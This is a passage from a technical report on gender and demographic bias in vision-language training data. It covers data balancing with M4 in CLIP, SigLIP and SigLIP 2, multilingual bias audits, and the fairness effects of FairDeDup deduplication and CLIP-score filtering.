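Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried keeping the pictures of people and replacing gendered words in their captions with neutral ones, so that "female" became "person", "gentlemen" became "people" and "she" became "the person". The captions then no longer connect a gender with an occupation. They found that this had a minimal effect on accuracy. They present it as a demonstration that the approach is feasible and leave the rest to future work.

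They report no bias results for these models, so it is unclear whether neutral wording reduces bias. It might help with a problem that Seshadri and colleagues found in captions for Stable Diffusion, where writers often state the gender of a female mechanic but not of a male one. If "female mechanic" became "mechanic", the word "mechanic" alone would appear with more pictures of women. But the pictures would stay the same, and if most of the mechanics in them are men, CLIP can still learn to associate "mechanic" with men.

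Neutral captions could also weaken the model's ability to recognise gender. CLIP learns what "woman" means from captions that contain the word, and a model trained without them could not use the word in a search. A developer would have to neutralise only some captions, perhaps those that mention an occupation, and then test again whether the model recognises gender.

### Limits of the experiment

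The comparison is strong evidence that balancing reduces gender bias in small CLIP models, because the team varied the data deliberately, repeated each run and found the effect on three different test sets. It is much weaker evidence about other groups or kinds of harm, because the team only measured associations between perceived gender, with two values, and occupations. M4 can also balance age and skin tone, but the team did not test whether this works in the CLIP experiment. They also did not test the crime-related labels that caused some of the most serious errors in OpenAI's original CLIP.

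The tests also measure bias only in classification, although many people use CLIP for search. Girrbach and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Wang, Liu and Wang searched 1,000 COCO images with gender-neutral queries and found that about 6.4 of the top 10 results showed men. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did not report a score of this kind, which would show whether balancing affects search results. They also tested CLIP on its own, not as part of a larger system. *From Global to Local* (2025) measures bias more broadly, in 29 existing CLIP models and also in captioning and in answering questions about pictures.

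Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing is "impactful but insufficient" for fair behaviour, and recommend combining it with methods that intervene during or after training. Their evidence supports the conclusion better than the recommendation. They show that some bias remains after balancing, but they did not test how much more bias other methods would remove when combined with M4 in CLIP. They note that they did not examine which sensitive attributes matter or which associations are acceptable, and they suggest validating the work on Casual Conversations, a dataset in which people stated their own attributes.

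### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest follow-up comes from Google DeepMind itself and examines what happens without balancing. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained SigLIP models on 1, 10 and 100 billion different pairs from the web. All the models in the comparison saw 100 billion examples in total, so those with less data saw each pair more often. Given a random ImageNet picture, they preferred "Male" to "Female" this often:

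| Model | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP B | 83.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| SigLIP L | 88.2% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| SigLIP H | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% |

A hundred times as much data made no consistent difference. In the CLIP experiment, too, more training on unbalanced data did not reduce representation bias. Wang and colleagues also had the models choose between pairs of occupations for FairFace photographs, such as "nurse" or "doctor" and "secretary" or "manager", and found that association bias did not fall when the training data grew from 10 to 100 billion image-text pairs. Their results make it unlikely that developers can solve the problem just by collecting more pictures from the same source.

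The team did try balancing across languages. Seven languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Maori, together made up about 0.8% of the data, and the team raised each one to 1%. Retrieval in these languages improved significantly, while results for common languages fell slightly. This method repeats pairs from scarce groups, whereas M4 mostly drops pairs from common ones. The team did not test its effect on gender bias, but a similar approach might avoid the loss of pictures of people.

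The effect of model size is less clear. The largest encoders in the CLIP experiment had about 100 million parameters, while SigLIP 2 includes a model with a billion. Tschannen and colleagues report that larger models tend to have less representation bias, which they say agrees with the earlier CLIP results. Wang and colleagues' SigLIP models don't show this trend. Among those trained on 100 billion pairs, the largest chose "Male" slightly more often than the smallest.

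Surveys of existing models suggest that findings about data should matter for larger models too. Ghate and colleagues surveyed 55 architectures and found that the differences between them had minimal impact on bias. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 models. The rank correlation between model size and performance was 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 on CelebA, where one attribute can mislead the model, and 0.05 on UrbanCars, where several can. The size and quality of the training data were more consistently related to accuracy on the group a model handled worst. These tests concern misleading correlations in general, and neither survey compares balanced and unbalanced data.

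Repeating the experiment outside Google would require different data, because WebLI is private. Wang and colleagues say that company policy prevents them from releasing their raw data, metadata or pipeline code, but that others could collect similar pairs from public web pages. The labels of people are harder to replace, but another group could use the gender labels that Girrbach and colleagues made for LAION-400M and search the captions for occupations. The group could then train one model on the original pairs and another on a balanced selection, and publish the selection and both models.

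## Balancing with cleaner data and at larger scale: SigLIP and SigLIP 2

Balancing made the CLIP models worse at retrieval, but Google had filtered their training data only lightly, mainly to remove personal information and inappropriate content. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also trained two SigLIP models on a cleaner subset of WebLI. To create this subset, they used existing models to score how well each caption matched its image, and discarded the pairs with low scores. They trained one SigLIP model on the subset without balancing and the other on a version balanced using M4 with proxies. Both models had B/16 image encoders (about 100 million parameters and 16-pixel patches) and processed 10 billion examples during training, ten times as many as the CLIP models.

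### Choosing between two pictures

For CLIP, the team had measured association bias by comparing the probability of an occupation with that of an empty caption. SigLIP's scores are not calibrated, which means that a score of 0.8 does not correspond to being right 80% of the time. The team therefore switched to a test that needs only a choice. They drew one picture of a man and one of a woman at random and had the model pick the one that shows, say, a nurse. The bias for that occupation is

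$$\left|p(\text{man})-p(\text{woman})\right|,$$

where $p(\text{man})$ is the share of draws in which the model picks the man. A model that picks him 69% of the time has a gap of 38 points. The paper gives the largest gap over all occupations, in percentage points:

| Test set | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

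Balancing reduced the largest gap by between 12% (UTKFace) and 28% (MIAP). On FairFace, the unbalanced model chose the same gender in 69% of draws for its most skewed occupation, and the balanced model did so in 65%.

The result depends only on which picture scores higher, so the lack of calibration doesn't affect it. However, even a tiny preference counts as a gap of 100 points if it is perfectly consistent. Image search also ranks pictures by score, so this test is closer to real use than the empty caption was. In a large collection, the skew at the top of the ranking can be much greater than in random pairs. If half the pictures show men and the scores for each gender follow bell curves of equal width, the favoured gender would make up about 88% of the top 1% of results with a gap of 38.8 points, and about 82% with a gap of 29.9 points.

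These gaps are for the worst occupation, so they are not comparable with the CLIP results, which were averaged over occupations. The team did not train a SigLIP model with plain balancing. In the CLIP experiments, plain balancing reduced association bias more than balancing with proxies did, so it might have done better here too.

### Accuracy without the earlier loss

This time balancing did not make retrieval worse. All six scores rose slightly (in percent, with recall at 5 for retrieval):

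| Test | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ten labelled pictures per category | 70.7 | 71.4 |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| COCO, image to caption | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| COCO, caption to image | 73.4 | 73.7 |
| Flickr30K, image to caption | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Flickr30K, caption to image | 94.3 | 94.9 |

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest that better data and a better architecture can offset the loss in performance from balancing. The experiment cannot show which of these mattered, because the SigLIP models differed from the CLIP models in data, loss function and training length. Separating the causes would require, for example, training CLIP models on the filtered data with and without balancing, and SigLIP models on the unfiltered data with and without balancing.

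Training length alone could be the explanation. The CLIP models probably lost retrieval accuracy because balancing left them with fewer pictures of people. A model trained on ten times as many examples may still get enough of those pictures, whatever its loss function or filter.

The scores also come without error margins, and there is only one model of each kind, so a rise of 0.3 points could be chance. All six scores moved in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but they are not independent because they describe the same two models. It is safest to conclude only that balancing did not visibly hurt performance in this setting, not that it improved the model.

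### SigLIP 2: balancing in a released model

In February 2025, Google DeepMind released SigLIP 2, a family of publicly downloadable encoders trained on data balanced with the same method. The image encoders come in four sizes: B (86 million parameters), L (303 million), So400m (400 million) and g (1 billion).

The data again came from WebLI and included 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages. English web pages supplied 90% of the training pairs and pages in other languages supplied 10%, as earlier research on cultural diversity had recommended. The models trained on 40 billion examples.

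Tschannen and colleagues describe the balancing in only a few sentences. They do not give the target shares, the list of labels or the fraction of pairs they kept, and they do not mention proxies. They also do not explain how they labelled non-English captions. In the earlier experiments, M4's text-search patterns had to handle only English captions. Without new patterns for each language, M4 would have had only the image labels for the non-English 10% of the data.

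### Representation bias by model size

To measure representation bias, Tschannen and colleagues tested how often a model associates a random picture with men rather than women. The score is the distance of this share from 50%, so it ranges from 0 for a model with no preference to 50 for one that always picks the same gender. The older SigLIP L/16 model associated about 85.5% of the pictures with men, so its score is 35.5.

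The paper also reports an income gap, based on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes around the world. This is the largest difference in zero-shot accuracy between income levels, in percentage points. At 256 pixels, or 224 for So400m/14, the results were:

| Encoder and resolution | Representation bias, SigLIP | Representation bias, SigLIP 2 | Income gap, SigLIP | Income gap, SigLIP 2 |
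|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32, 256 pixels | – | 16.6 | – | 33.3 |
| B/16, 256 pixels | 35.6 | 19.4 | 30.2 | 29.7 |
| L/16, 256 pixels | 35.5 | 7.3 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| So400m/14, 224 pixels | 33.3 | 7.4 | 30.5 | 29.7 |
| So400m/16, 256 pixels | 37.3 (multilingual version) | 7.2 | 31.6 (multilingual version) | 28.4 |
| g/16, 256 pixels | – | 7.9 | – | 28.1 |

(B/16 was also available at 224 pixels, where the bias fell from 36.6 to 17.2.)

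The share of random pictures for which the L/16 model chose one gender fell sharply, from 85.5% to 57.3%. The B/16 model improved much less, to 69.4%.

Most of the advantage that Tschannen and colleagues report for larger models appears between B and L. The billion-parameter model scores slightly worse than L at 256 pixels (7.9 against 7.3) and slightly better at 384 pixels (4.9 against 6.6). Size made little difference among the older SigLIP models. Small differences in the table mean little, because the score for So400m/16 rises from 7.2 at 256 pixels to 11.0 at 384 pixels.

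The step may instead come from an extra round of fine-tuning, on 4 billion examples, that only the B models went through. During this round, a larger SigLIP 2 model helped select the examples the small model could learn most from, and training skipped the rest, which was half of the candidates for B/16 and three quarters for B/32. The selection did not take gender into account, so it could have shifted the balance that the earlier filtering achieved. In the CLIP experiments, representation bias depended mostly on the data a model was trained on last. Comparing the B models before and after this round would test this explanation, but the paper does not include that comparison.

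### How much of the gain comes from balancing

Google DeepMind did not train a version of SigLIP 2 without balancing, and balancing was one of many changes. A temporary decoder trained the image encoder to support captioning and to locate the regions that a phrase describes. For the last fifth of training, the encoder also learned to match the features of a whole image from partial views and to fill in the features of hidden patches. The languages also differed, and training was four times as long as in the SigLIP balancing experiment.

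Adding languages does not seem to reduce the bias, since the multilingual version of the older SigLIP has a representation bias of 37.3, slightly higher than that of the English models. Longer training does not seem to help either, since the unbalanced SigLIP models of Wang and colleagues were still strongly biased toward "Male" after 100 billion examples. The added losses remain a possible cause of the improvement, but they contain no term for gender, whereas balancing targets it directly and reduced the same bias in CLIP. Balancing is therefore probably the main cause, though how much it contributed is unknown.

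The effect of balancing on accuracy is harder to isolate. At 256 pixels, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.5% for SigLIP L/16 to 82.5% for SigLIP 2. On COCO, the share of captions for which the model ranked the correct image first rose from 51.2% to 54.7%. The new training losses could have produced these gains and masked a small drop in accuracy from balancing. Still, SigLIP 2 is some evidence that a model trained on balanced data can be competitive.

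### What the fairness tests left out

Overall accuracy on Dollar Street improved, but the gap between income levels barely changed. For L/16, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 55.2%, while the gap shrank by less than one percentage point. Tschannen and colleagues also compared accuracy across world regions on GeoDE, another dataset of everyday objects, and found very small benefits or none. This is unsurprising, since balancing men and women in the data does not add images of poor households.

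The paper also omits a more important measurement, association bias, so it does not show whether balancing weakened the link between gender and occupation as intended. Low representation bias does not imply low association bias, because the CLIP experiments showed that representation bias can change quickly while associations change slowly. SigLIP 2 could associate a picture of a car almost equally with men and women and still match "nurse" to women. The two-image test could check this, and since the weights are public, anyone with labelled pictures could run it.

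### An audit in ten languages

Outside researchers have tested SigLIP 2 for other associations. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared it with three other multilingual CLIP-style models in ten languages, using faces from FairFace and PATA. The languages differ in how much web text exists in them and in whether their grammar marks gender.

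The audit used captions to look for stereotypes about crime, about what psychologists call communion (with pairs such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy"), and about agency (with pairs such as "powerful" and "powerless"). SigLIP 2 had smaller skews in agency and communion, but it reproduced the crime associations found in English and amplified them in Xhosa, a language with few captions on the web. All four models, including SigLIP 2, also showed more gender skew than their English-only baselines.

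The pattern fits the design of the balancing, since M4 removes only the correlations on its list, and the published descriptions mention occupations but not crimes. The results in other languages probably depend more on the text encoder. SigLIP 2 uses a single encoder for all its languages, and Al Sahili and colleagues found that sharing an encoder carries English gender stereotypes into languages without grammatical gender. A multilingual model with more loosely connected encoders largely avoided this. Balancing English captions more thoroughly might therefore also help speakers of other languages, but the audit did not test that.

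The size of these effects is uncertain. Al Sahili and colleagues translated the captions with a language model and checked only a few translations, so some of the skew in Xhosa could come from awkward wording. Their relative measure of skew can also exaggerate small differences. Since no unbalanced copy of SigLIP 2 exists, the audit can measure the released model's bias but not how much worse it would have been without balancing.

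### Whether the gain reaches larger systems

Tschannen and colleagues also tested SigLIP 2 by connecting it to Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. The combination did better with SigLIP 2 than with SigLIP on a broad range of tasks. None of these tests measured fairness.

Research on other systems suggests that a less biased encoder would only partly help. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) tested reducing gender bias in either the image side or the text side of a model. For CLIP, in the harder of two settings, debiasing only the image encoder with the more effective of two methods lowered the bias score from 0.30 to 0.08, close to the 0.07 reached by debiasing the whole model. In PaliGemma 2, the Google system whose recipe Tschannen and colleagues adapted, the text side was the main source of bias, and debiasing it alone lowered the score to 0.01. If SigLIP 2 behaves similarly in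 such a system, balancing the encoder's data would leave most of the bias in place.

How much image and text processing each contribute to gender bias varies from system to system. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests that replaced a model's internal activations to find which layers contribute to this bias. The tests used questions like "Is there a female nurse in the photo?", with different genders and occupations. Vision layers accounted for about 30% of the effect in LLaVA-1.5 and 44–48% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. In InstructBLIP, they contributed almost nothing when the question named an occupation, but dominated when it did not. (The contributions of different layers overlap, so they do not add up to 100%.) A balanced encoder might therefore make a noticeable difference in one product and none in another.

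A language model can also override what the encoder passes on. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) studied this in four systems, none built on SigLIP 2, using more than 800 generated pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. When asked for a description, three of the four systems almost always used neutral words such as "person". When required to guess the worker's gender, all four usually answered "male", even for jobs that women mostly hold. For hairdressers, 92% of whom are women in the United States, the systems answered "male" for 88–97% of the pictures.

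To see where this preference arises, the researchers mapped each image patch's internal vector into the model's word-vector space and found the 20 nearest words from a balanced list of male and female terms. They counted a patch as leaning female at a given layer if most of those words were female terms, such as "mother" and "wife". Male associations grew stronger from the early layers to the late ones, while female associations peaked partway through and weakened before the answer. For babysitters, the models often answered "male" despite having a female association internally.

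This matters for data balancing because the weakening happens inside the language model, after the image encoder has processed the image. An encoder with no preference between men and women would remove one source of the male default, but the language model could still produce it. The evidence is indirect because Marin-Llobet and colleagues did not swap encoders. A direct test would be to build the same system with SigLIP and with SigLIP 2 and compare the guesses.

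### Tracing balanced data in other models

SigLIP 2 shows that a large developer can include demographic balancing in a full-scale pretraining run. It is much harder to find out how many other developers have done so. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 systems, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemma 3. The researchers presented a photograph as the user's own, asked for a story about an imaginary person, and compared the characters' jobs and other traits between groups of users. All 20 systems showed gender and racial bias. On a scale from 0 to 100, gender bias in the stories ranged from 14.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 48.0 for one version of InternVL3.5.

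Hirota and colleagues could not determine how much of this variation comes from training data, because most developers disclose too little about their data and the training that follows pretraining. The proprietary systems were generally less biased, but this could just as easily reflect later safety training or repeated corrections after release as a better balance of images. Model size did not reliably explain the differences either. Google DeepMind did balance SigLIP 2's data, but it released the model's weights without the balanced dataset or the settings that produced it, which leaves outsiders with little to check.

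## Removing near-duplicates without losing minority groups: FairDeDup

The web contains many copies of the same pictures, so developers remove duplicates to save training time and money. Doing so can unintentionally change each demographic group's share of the data, as OpenAI's safety filter did. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured this side effect on LAION-400M and changed a common deduplication method to reduce it.

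### How SemDeDup works

Identical files are easy to find. It is harder to recognise a photograph that several websites have cropped, recoloured or given a new border. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, developed a method that compares the content of images instead of their pixels:

1. Convert each image into a vector with a pretrained CLIP image encoder.
2. Divide the vectors into 50,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places similar vectors around a common centre.
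3. Within each cluster, calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of images, and treat two images as duplicates if it exceeds a threshold, written $1-\epsilon$.
4. From each set of duplicates, keep the image least similar to the cluster's centre and drop the rest, along with their captions.

Comparing images only within clusters makes the search for near-duplicates practical. It takes about 40,000 times fewer calculations than comparing every pair, which would take about $1.9\times10^{17}$ for a dataset of 440 million images. The whole procedure took about 1% as much computing time as training a CLIP model on the full dataset.

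Abbas and colleagues tested SemDeDup on LAION-440M, a filtered part of LAION's English data. Half the images had a near-duplicate at a strict threshold of 0.97. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. A CLIP model trained on half the data, for half as many steps, reached 68.3% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 68.7% for a model trained on the full dataset.

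### How deduplication can change the demographic mix

Deduplication can shift the shares of groups in two ways. First, if websites copy pictures of men more often than pictures of women, removing the copies lowers the share of men, whichever copy stays. Second, the choice of copy can shift the shares, but only when a set of duplicates shows different people. This happens when the threshold is loose. Abbas and colleagues had to lower it to about 0.88 to halve LAION-440M, and at that level a set can include separate photographs of similar scenes. A set might then contain a male and a female doctor in the same pose, and the rule in step 4 decides which picture stays.

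That rule has little effect on accuracy. When Abbas and colleagues kept 40% of the data, ImageNet accuracy was 66.9% whether they kept the images furthest from the centre or random ones, and 66.7% when they kept the closest. Developers can therefore choose which duplicates to keep by another criterion. The video pipeline in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), for example, keeps the duplicate with the highest resolution, which could favour people filmed with better cameras. Slyman and colleagues chose duplicates in a way that favours under-represented groups.

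### What FairDeDup changes

FairDeDup keeps the first three steps of SemDeDup and replaces the fourth. The developer lists the groups in plain words. Slyman and colleagues used 110 descriptions, from simple ones such as "woman" to combinations of age, race and gender such as "old southeast asian man". They put each into three short templates, such as "A photo of a …", and averaged the three text vectors from CLIP to get a prototype, a vector that stands for the group. The closer an image's vector is to the prototype, the better the image is assumed to represent the group.

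Within each cluster, the algorithm then works through the images:

1. Pick an image that it has not yet processed and find its neighbourhood, meaning all the images in the cluster whose similarity to it exceeds the threshold.
2. In the first neighbourhood, keep the image with the highest average similarity to all the prototypes.
3. In every later neighbourhood, find the prototype with the lowest average similarity to the images kept so far, and keep the image closest to that prototype.
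4. Update the averages, mark the whole neighbourhood as processed, and repeat until no images are left.

FairDeDup keeps separate averages for each cluster, partly so that many processors can work on different clusters without exchanging information. Separate averages also prevent an imbalance in one cluster from being offset by the opposite imbalance in another. For example, if one cluster consisted mostly of doctors and another mostly of nurses, an algorithm that tracked only the overall average could keep too few women among the doctors and make up for it with extra women among the nurses. The total would look balanced, but the stereotype would be stronger. Where a cluster matches an occupation, separate averages also let FairDeDup address association bias without the occupation labels that M4 needs.

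### A small example

Suppose that a cluster of doctors has four neighbourhoods, each with one picture of a man and one of a woman, and that there are only two prototypes. All the numbers are invented:

| Neighbourhood | Picture | Similarity to centre | Similarity to "woman" | Similarity to "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 1 | Woman | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
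| 2 | Woman | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 3 | Man | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Woman | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 4 | Man | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

SemDeDup keeps the picture with the lower similarity to the centre each time, which leaves three men and one woman.

FairDeDup keeps the man in the first neighbourhood because his average similarity to the two prototypes is 0.235, against 0.23 for the woman. The running averages are then 0.20 for "woman" and 0.27 for "man", so it keeps the woman in the second neighbourhood. The average for "woman" rises to 0.235 but is still slightly below the 0.24 for "man", so it also keeps the woman in the third. The averages are then 0.243 for "woman" and 0.227 for "man", so it keeps the man in the fourth. The result is two men and two women.

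However, FairDeDup balances average similarities rather than numbers of people. If CLIP's similarity to "man" were 0.05 higher for every picture in the table, the average for "woman" would stay lower throughout, and the algorithm would keep one man and three women. Such an offset is plausible, since CLIP-style models tend to score "man" higher than "woman" even for pictures without people. Slyman and colleagues describe no correction for it. With 110 prototypes, a description that rarely has a high similarity to any picture could determine many of the choices.

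### Three CLIP models compared

Slyman and colleagues trained three CLIP models with ViT-B/16 image encoders. The first used all 375 million pairs of LAION-400M that were still available, the second a half selected by SemDeDup, and the third a half selected by FairDeDup. Accuracy hardly changed (in percent):

| Test | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, correct label ranked first | 66.4 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
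| ImageNet, correct label in top five | 89.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-100, correct label in top five | 93.4 | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Flickr30K, caption to image, recall at 5 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 87.1 |
| COCO, caption to image, recall at 5 | 63.3 | 63.2 | 62.6 |

FairDeDup scored 0.2 to 1 point below SemDeDup on all six retrieval measures in the paper's appendix. The difference is small, but Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also found that retrieval got worse after balancing with M4.

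The first fairness test used FACET. For each of its 52 classes of people, the researchers calculated recall, the share of people in the class whom the model labelled correctly, and compared it between groups. If a model recognised 80% of male guitarists and 70% of female ones, the gap would be 10 points. The table gives the average gap over classes and the largest gap, in percentage points:

| Groups compared | Measure | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
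|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine presentation | Average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| | Largest | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin | Average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| | Largest | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger | Average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| | Largest | 26.8 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older | Average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| | Largest | 25.2 | 24.8 | 15.3 |

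SemDeDup widened the gender gaps but narrowed the age gaps. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup in seven of the eight rows, mainly by reducing the largest gaps. It barely improved on SemDeDup's average gap, which was 9.5 points across the four comparisons, compared with 9.4 for FairDeDup and 9.1 for the full data.

The largest gaps are the least reliable, because each depends on a single class. Slyman and colleagues included classes with as few as 25 people in a group, and at that size chance can easily move recall by 10 points.

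The second test measured image search on 11,000 FairFace photographs. The team used 240 queries that say nothing about demographics, such as "A photo of a smart person", and looked at the top 1,000 results for each. The skew of a group is

$$\ln\frac{\text{share of the group in the results}}{\text{share of the group in the dataset}},$$

so it is zero when the results match the dataset. MaxSkew is the value for the most over-represented group and MinSkew the value for the most under-represented one, here without its minus sign. NDKL combines the skews of all groups at different cut-offs in the ranking. Lower is better for all three:

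| Attribute | Measure | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | MinSkew | 0.159 | 0.223 | 0.182 |
| | MaxSkew | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| | NDKL | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Race | MinSkew | 0.545 | 0.583 | 0.513 |
| | MaxSkew | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| | NDKL | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| Age | MinSkew | 0.618 | 0.702 | 0.647 |
| | MaxSkew | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.296 |
| | NDKL | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.028 |

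For gender, a MinSkew of 0.159 means the disadvantaged gender appeared about 15% less often than it should have. SemDeDup raised this shortfall to 20% and FairDeDup to 17%. For race, FairDeDup did better than both other models on every measure, but the most disadvantaged group still appeared about 40% less often than its share of the dataset would predict.

Across both tests, FairDeDup did worse than SemDeDup on only three results, all of them about age. One possible reason is that the list of descriptions includes old people, young people, children and babies but not middle-aged people, so FairDeDup has no prototype for the middle age group that both tests use.

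FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup in 14 of the 17 rows in the two fairness tables, including all of those for gender, skin tone and race. But it did worse than the full dataset in nine of the 17, including four of the five for gender. A developer who has already decided to deduplicate has good reason to prefer FairDeDup, but the results do not support pruning as a way to make the original data fairer. Each condition had only one model, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

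### A count on labelled pictures

The model results do not reveal whether FairDeDup kept more pictures of minority groups. To check this directly, Slyman and colleagues applied both methods to the FACET images, whose labels are known, using 50 clusters and ten random starting points. The percentages are the shares of everyone outside the largest category, for example everyone not labelled masculine:

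| Pictures | Gender | Skin tone | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before pruning | 32.92 | 51.28 | 44.74 |
| Kept by SemDeDup | 31.91 | 50.46 | 43.62 |
| Kept by FairDeDup | 32.29 | 51.06 | 44.06 |

SemDeDup reduced each share by about one point. FairDeDup recovered roughly 40% of the loss for gender and age and about 70% for skin tone. The difference between the two methods is statistically significant, but the ten trials used the same pictures and differed only in how the algorithm clustered them. The trials show a small, consistent effect on FACET, but they don't establish the same effect on web data.

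The paper does not include the most important count, the one for LAION-400M itself. Another team could now use the labels from Girrbach and colleagues to compare what the two methods keep.

### Biased vectors and shorter training

FairDeDup depends on OpenAI's CLIP to identify duplicate images and the demographic groups shown in them. Slyman and colleagues acknowledge that the selection inherits CLIP's biases, and that the groups it identifies reflect social norms more than people's identities. If CLIP distinguishes people less well in groups that were rare in its training data, it will rate their pictures as more similar, and deduplication will remove more of them. FairDeDup cannot prevent this, because it still keeps only one picture per neighbourhood.

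CLIP can be unreliable at detecting duplicates. In *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (2025), which describes how a Southeast Asian image dataset was built, a CLIP encoder found duplicates with only 33% precision, compared with 59% for SigLIP. The test did not compare regions, so it is unclear whether CLIP does worse on Southeast Asian pictures than on others.

The clusters can also reflect demographics. If k-means puts male and female dancers into separate clusters, each cluster has almost no pictures of the other gender for FairDeDup to choose from. Slyman and colleagues found such clusters, including close-up stock photographs divided by gender and age.

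All three models trained for 16 epochs, or passes through their data, so the full-data model took 183,000 steps and the two pruned models took about half as many. Any difference between the full-data model and the pruned models could therefore come from the shorter training as well as from the data selection. In the CLIP experiments of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, longer training on unbalanced data increased association bias, so shorter training might explain some of the improvements over the full dataset. The comparison between SemDeDup and FairDeDup does not have this problem.

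Developers could also realistically choose to train for longer. Abbas and colleagues found that a model trained on half the data overtook the full-data model on ImageNet, 69.2% to 68.7%, when it trained for 75% as many steps instead of 50%. These experiments don't show how the extra steps would affect the fairness results.

A model trained on a random half of LAION-400M would have helped to separate these effects. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (Dias, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) used such a control for face recognition. Removing duplicates, which were 15% of the images, raised accuracy from 97.20% to 97.27%, while removing the same number of images of each person at random gave 97.18%. The same design could test whether SemDeDup's wider gender gaps come from which images it removes or from less data and training.

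### Later research on pruning and fairness

An early check in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), the source of SemDeDup's rule for choosing images, suggested that pruning was harmless. Removing 20% of ImageNet barely changed accuracy for most classes and lowered it very slightly for the classes that were already hardest.

Heavier pruning can do much more damage. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, found that one pruning method with high average accuracy removed entire classes when it cut CIFAR-100 to a tenth of its size. They propose a quota for each class in proportion to its error rate, with images dropped at random within the class. A class with a 40% error rate would keep four times as large a share of its images as a class with a 10% error rate, if it has enough images. Halving CIFAR-100 this way raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4% but lowered average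 accuracy by just under 6 points. The method requires a label for every image, which web data lack.

In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared selection methods on ten datasets in which a misleading feature is correlated with the correct label, such as water behind waterbirds. They kept the number of training steps fixed and found that methods that select by distance in a vector space, as SemDeDup does, left the misleading correlation about as strong as random selection did. This is consistent with the shifts of only about one point in the FACET count.

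Another selection used the true group labels to equalise the groups as far as possible. With 40% of the data, it gave higher accuracy on the worst group than random selection did in seven of the ten datasets, and lower accuracy in three. In very small balanced subsets, choosing the hardest examples from each group gave results equal to or worse than choosing at random.

Within a group, FairDeDup keeps the picture that CLIP matches most strongly to a description such as "old woman", rather than a random one. This may favour people whose appearance CLIP associates most strongly with the group. Slyman and colleagues did not test whether it makes the remaining pictures of a group less varied.

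## Quality and language filters that remove some groups more than others

Besides removing duplicates, many developers filter image-text pairs by how well the caption matches the image and whether the caption is in English. These filters often discard more than half of the data, compared with about 5% for DALL·E 2's safety filter. They also remove some groups more than others.

### How a CLIP-score filter ranks pairs

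In the most common quality filter, which LAION used, an existing CLIP model scores each pair by the cosine similarity between the image and caption vectors, and the developer keeps the pairs that score above a threshold. LAION-400M's threshold was 0.3. DataComp's standard version keeps the top 30% of CommonPool, which means a threshold of 0.281 with one of OpenAI's CLIP models and 0.243 with a larger one.

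A pair can score low because its caption is useless, such as a file name, or because CLIP underrates a good match, for instance when the caption is in a language that was rare in CLIP's training data. The filter treats both cases alike. Developers choose the threshold by training models on the filtered data and testing them on benchmarks such as ImageNet, so they will not notice the loss of good pairs unless the benchmarks test for its effects.

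Even a small difference between groups' average scores can change their shares of the filtered data. Suppose the scores for pictures of men and women follow bell curves of equal width, and the women's average is 0.12 standard deviations lower. A threshold that passes 30% of the men's pictures then passes 26% of the women's. If the unfiltered data had equal numbers of each, the filtered data has about 15% more pictures of men than of women. With a stricter threshold that passes only 10% of the men's pictures, the surplus grows to about 24%.

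### An audit of CommonPool

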